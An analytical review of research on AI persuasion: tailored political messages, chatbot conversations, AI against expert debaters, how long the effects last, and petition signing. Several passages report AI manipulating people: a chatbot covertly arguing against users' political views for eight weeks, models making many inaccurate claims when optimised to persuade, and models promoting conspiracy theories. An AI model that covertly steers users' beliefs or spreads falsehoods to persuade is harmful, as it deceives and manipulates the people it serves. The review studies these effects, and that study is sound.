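Political campaigns have long tailored messages to what they know about individual readers, a practice called microtargeting. An LLM can do this for millions of people at almost no cost.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that personal tailoring often makes a message more persuasive. In seven small studies with 1,788 participants, they used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits. The prompts were as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". More extraverted people preferred the iPhone ad written for extraverts, and people who put more weight on fairness or loyalty preferred climate appeals based on those values. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction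 and 20 were statistically significant.

Most of these studies compared tailored messages with messages written for a different kind of person, and only the last used a generic message for comparison. In that study, ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose personalities the researchers knew from earlier surveys. People who first saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than people who first saw a generic ad. For sneakers, the personalized ad had no significant advantage.

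*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether personal tailoring makes messages more persuasive on policy issues. The 8,587 participants gave details such as their age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote the messages, each on one of four issues. Some participants got a message tailored to between one and nine of their details, some got one tailored to false details, and some got an untailored one. A control group got no message.

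| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false details | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

*Persuasive effects of GPT-4's messages in points, from Hackenburg and Margetts. The average gives more weight to the more precise estimates.*

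Tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones on average. The difference is not significant, but the published test result implies an interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points, so a large average benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely. On China sanctions and NATO, the generic messages were significantly better. Each additional detail given to GPT-4 added only a non-significant 0.13 points.

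Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best arguments for a policy may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a particular group believes, or stereotype its members in a way that puts them off. The tailoring was also hard to notice. Readers of tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves.

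Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. In two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school teaching with 1,819, GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. It used a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background and politics, or a six-turn conversation. The conversation used either direct argument or motivational interviewing, a therapy technique that draws out people's own reasons to change.

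The messages and the direct conversations all moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Motivational interviewing tended to do worst, and it had no significant effect on immigration. The researchers say they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more between the approaches. That is over a third of the total effect, so tailoring or conversation could provide a worthwhile improvement that was too small to detect reliably.

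Argyle and colleagues also compared the text of the generic and tailored messages. The presentation differed, but one-sentence summaries of the main arguments largely overlapped. GPT-4 apparently changed its presentation more than its arguments, which may be why tailoring made so little difference to persuasion.

### Why the results on tailoring differ

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison group. The gap between a matched message and a mismatched one has two parts:

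matched − mismatched = (matched − generic) + (generic − mismatched)

The gap between correctly tailored and mismatched messages combines any benefit of tailoring with the harm done by tailoring a message to the wrong person. In Hackenburg and Margetts's averages, correctly tailored messages were 1.37 points less persuasive than generic ones and mismatched messages were 3.08 points less persuasive, which leaves a gap of 1.71 points between them. On NATO, without generic messages for comparison, tailoring would have appeared to add 4.66 points, when the tailored messages were in fact 2.75 points less persuasive than the generic ones. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their studies cannot separate the benefit from the harm.

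The charity experiments show the same pattern in readers' ratings. In the second one, GPT-4.5's generic appeals scored 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its correctly tailored appeals 4.93, while those tailored to the wrong demographic group scored 4.55. Donations were less consistent. When AI and human appeals are combined, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment, but in the second they raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI appeals in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain the change. The human appeals were new, and the people who wrote the tailored ones were writing for people like themselves.

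The studies also measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues used people's ratings of how effective a message was, which are weak evidence of persuasion, and the amounts people said they would pay or donate. In their preregistered study, each person saw only one version of an ad and one of a political speech. Tailoring improved the ratings but had no significant effect on the amounts. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) likewise found that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the text suited their openness to experience, a personality trait. Two other teams, Hackenburg and Margetts, and Argyle and colleagues, measured opinions on the policies themselves, and neither found a clear benefit from tailoring.

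Studies also differ in what information about the reader they use to tailor messages. Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no effect from tailoring to simple demographics instead of psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information. They agreed that GPT-4 may not have personalized the messages enough and that other methods might work better.

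Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about a newer review by Teeny and Matz, says a common theme of the research is that individualized messages have an advantage over generic ones. That is too strong for political messages, given the results on policy opinions. The objection to demographics is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it by comparing messages tailored to personality with generic ones and measuring whether readers changed their opinion of a policy.

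## Conversations with AI, and influence outside survey experiments

The Stanford participants read one text and could not reply to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured how much a conversation adds. The experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, involved 76,977 British adults and 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 0–100 scale, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. Some participants read a 200-word static message instead of chatting. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) more than its static message did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%).

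These figures imply that the static messages alone had an effect of about 7 points, so most of the persuasion did not require a conversation. A nine-minute chat also gives people more text and more time with the issue than a 200-word message, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of replying to what someone says. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from conversation, but their experiments were much smaller.

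### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The researchers also varied the models, their instructions and what they knew about the participant.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply at each turn (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
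| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |

*Gains in points on the 0–100 scale, from The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI.*

Facts seem to matter most. Models told to supply information had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the participant's moral values worked less well than the instruction only to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers randomized the strategies but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have contributed.

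The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points.

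Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, whose developers each use their own post-training methods, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Using personal data increased the persuasive effect by less than half a point, in line with the weak results for tailored static messages.

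Some of the settings that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use information lowered its share to 62%, from 78% with other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would have an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. However, false claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy is therefore more likely a by-product of making many claims than the reason the claims persuade people.

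### Debates, conspiracy theories and elections

Earlier conversation studies had suggested that chatbots could be more persuasive than GPT-3's static messages. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those details, it had no significant advantage. Personal data mattered more in this study than in the British experiments, but the sample was far smaller.

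In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers varied the AI's instructions to find out why. An AI that offered relevant facts and counterarguments, but was not told to persuade, reduced belief by 11.62 points (interval 7.92 to 15.32). Halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference. Only the version without facts did detectably worse than the standard one.

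In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted the AI more after it had promoted the theory. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened the promotion, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theory. Later corrections also reversed the effect. People are apparently not much better at resisting a misleading chatbot than an honest one, so a chatbot's effect on beliefs depends a good deal on how developers and operators set it up.

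Lin and colleagues tested chatbots in election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, describes the US experiment, in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Effects were larger in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to PsyPost, they fell by more than half when the chatbots could not use facts and evidence.

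### The contest with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who are good at persuading, which none of the experiments above did. It reports four experiments with 6,923 British participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants had a text conversation about one of ten policies with either a person or a recent model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

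The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
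| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

*Persuasive effects in points on the 0–100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals for AI's advantage, from Hackenburg and colleagues.*

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed someone's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which is not statistically significant.

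The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

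This is good evidence that the AI's advantage over experts depends on how much it can write in a given time. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves matter, because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together. The format also favored the AI, since human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The results may not carry over to speech or to conversations between people who know each other.

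The comparison with lay people is the most relevant to the Stanford finding of rough parity. In conversation, the newer models had almost three times the effect of lay people. Limiting the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect by just over 4 points, only about half of its advantage over lay people. The exact share is uncertain because it compares results from separate experiments, but it suggests that the newer models also use a limited number of words better than an untrained person does.

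### How long the effects last

Unlike Bai and colleagues, some later researchers followed up with their participants. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. PsyPost reports that in the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after some weeks.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, having 2,782 participants rate the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

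A small effect that remains after so many months is hard to explain as a demand effect, but most of the change had faded. A campaign that held such conversations in spring could expect little effect by autumn, unless repeated conversations add up, which the experiments did not test. If static messages fade at a similar rate, an effect of 2 to 4 points would shrink to about half a point.

### Opinions and actions

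Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

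Approaches that changed opinions more did not generally produce more signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 percentage points). A mixture of all the strategies was best for getting signatures (23.7 points). Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

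The correlation of 0.05 is too imprecise to establish that effects on opinion and effects on behavior are unrelated. With only 15 data points, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. All eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which makes any link harder to detect. Still, a ranking of persuaders by their effect on opinion, including the Stanford comparison between GPT-3 and lay writers, may not hold for their effect on behavior.

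AI also outperformed people in the only direct comparison of their effects on behavior. The final experiment in the contest with experts gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

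### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion among people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

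Eight weeks of covert argument by the chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the covert chatbot's effect would be just under 1 point and the open conversation's would be 9 points, close to the results of the British experiments.

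The gap is most likely due to how much argument people received. An openly persuasive conversation keeps someone on one policy for several minutes, with room for dozens of claims. A chatbot that waits for the policy to come up has few openings with people who mostly want help with other things, and it can't argue for long without revealing that it is trying to persuade. Timing may also have widened the gap, since opinions that shifted in the first weeks could have drifted back by the end, while the open conversation came last.

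Secrecy itself probably matters less. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect (a reduction in belief of 9.10 points). Labels on static messages also made little difference. But the field experiment varied secrecy and the amount of argument together, so we can't tell which made the covert chatbot so unpersuasive.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is sound for chatbots people use as everyday assistants, although a shift of 1 percentage point could still decide a very close vote if most voters used the same chatbot. The conclusion applies less well to static messages, which people see in their feeds and inboxes without agreeing to a discussion.

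### Competing readings of the Stanford finding

Bai and colleagues see their result as a reason for policymakers to act. They also think AI could help citizens who have political views but little skill in arguing for them.

Later evidence strengthens the case for action but is less encouraging about particular remedies. Earlier models matched lay writers, while newer ones have beaten champion debaters in text conversations, and the most persuasive settings tend to produce more false claims. Labels would probably leave most of a message's effect intact. Instructions to be accurate do limit the promotion of conspiracy theories, but only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them, and a small open model can be nearly as persuasive as a commercial one.

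The Stanford experiments offer little support for the hoped-for benefit. GPT-3 only matched lay writers, so using it would have saved a citizen some effort without making the argument more persuasive. The benefit is more plausible with today's models, but opponents can use them too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and activists, or it could entrench the organizations that already have the most money.

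Sceptics doubt that any of this matters much outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone is the easy part and getting their attention is the hard part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, likewise divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In its simplest form, the arithmetic is:

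average effect on the people targeted = share who take part × effect on those who do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose AI chatbot texted voters. Only 1.7% replied. Even if the chatbot had moved each respondent by 10 points, the average across everyone it texted would be 0.17 points, far below the effect of a Stanford message on someone who reads it.

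This is a strong objection to assuming that survey results apply to an electorate. AI could still help campaigns, because traditional methods have to win attention too. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful but would hardly transform politics.

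Tadepalli goes further and argues that the effects don't appear in practice. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many things move an election and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The result counts against a large effect of AI advertising, but an effect of a few tenths of a point would be invisible next to a polling error of four points.

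Foreign influence operations raise a similar problem. Tadepalli notes that none of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained traction with real audiences, but these were only the operations that OpenAI caught, and they used older models. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists more recent cases, including extremist groups that use AI to expand recruitment, but cautions that these examples do not show how effective the influence is.
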